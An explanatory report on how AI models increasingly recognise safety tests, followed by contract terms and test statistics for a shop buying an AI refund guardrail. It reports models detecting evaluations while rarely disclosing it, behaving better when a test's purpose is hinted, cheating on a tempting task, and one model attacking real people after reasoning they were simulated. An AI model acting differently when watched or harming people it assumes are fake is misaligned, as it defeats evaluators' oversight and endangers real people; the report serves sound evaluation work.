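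The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

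The 96% measures how often the model thought about the possibility, not how often it behaved differently. Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A shop cannot avoid the problem by changing supplier, either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones in recognising tests.

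It is less clear how knowing about a test affects a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and telling it a false aim changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

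*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, presented as tentative, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Some runs included an extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57% and 53%). This may fit the OpenAI result, because the line hints at the test's purpose.

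Developers do not always publish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic's automated audit found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A buyer needs to know the direction and size of the change more than the 43% figure.

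The shop can make its test harder to recognise by using real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses recent user conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how a new model will behave in use. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators usually cannot get such conversations because they are private. The shop already holds its own customers' messages, so it can insert attacks into copies of them if its privacy rules allow this.

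A small test on the live system would be even harder to recognise. Staff could pose as customers, attempt forbidden refunds to the shop's own cards, and cancel any that succeed. An attack could disturb a real order, so the shop should run only a few, and only ones that the copy has already handled safely.

If the agent pays out and logs that the customer looked fake, the tester should still count a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for this rule in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During an AISI test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

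### Contract terms

The shop can write the test into its purchase contract, starting with a performance threshold. Suppose that the guardrail must let through no more than 1% of the attacks in the published mix. The contract also has to say how many attacks the test uses and how many failures it allows, because a small test can reject a good product. Each test below gives a guardrail with a true failure rate of 1% less than a 5% chance of passing:

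| Attacks in the test | Failures allowed | Chance that a guardrail with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A guardrail twice as good as the contract requires would still fail the first test more than three-quarters of the time. The largest test is fairer to both buyer and vendor, provided the attacks are varied enough to count as separate trials.

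The contract should also let the shop retest at any time with new attacks, hire an outside tester and publish the results, whatever the terms of the vendor's standard licence. The shop should pay the tester, so that the tester does not depend on vendors. The vendor can reasonably ask for 30 days before publication to reply and to fix any flaw that attackers could exploit immediately. A small shop may lack the bargaining power to get this clause, but a trade association could negotiate one for all its members.

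An incident clause would require the vendor to tell the shop within, say, three days of learning that an attack has got past the guardrail at any customer, and to give notice before changing the filter. The shop can then suspend automatic refunds or repeat the test. The vendor will not hear about every incident and may define "incident" narrowly, so the contract should use the test's definition of harm. The shop should also keep its own logs in case of a dispute.

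Finally, part of the payment can depend on the result. Suppose the guardrail costs $100,000 a year and the shop withholds $30,000 until the product passes the 3,000-attack test. A vendor whose product has a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail the test about 8% of the time and lose $2,400 on average. If the true rate were 1%, the vendor would fail about 96% of the time and lose about $29,000 on average, so it would have a strong reason to improve the product or not to bid. Vendors will probably raise their prices to cover the risk. The withheld payment should also depend on meeting the limits for false alarms and delay.
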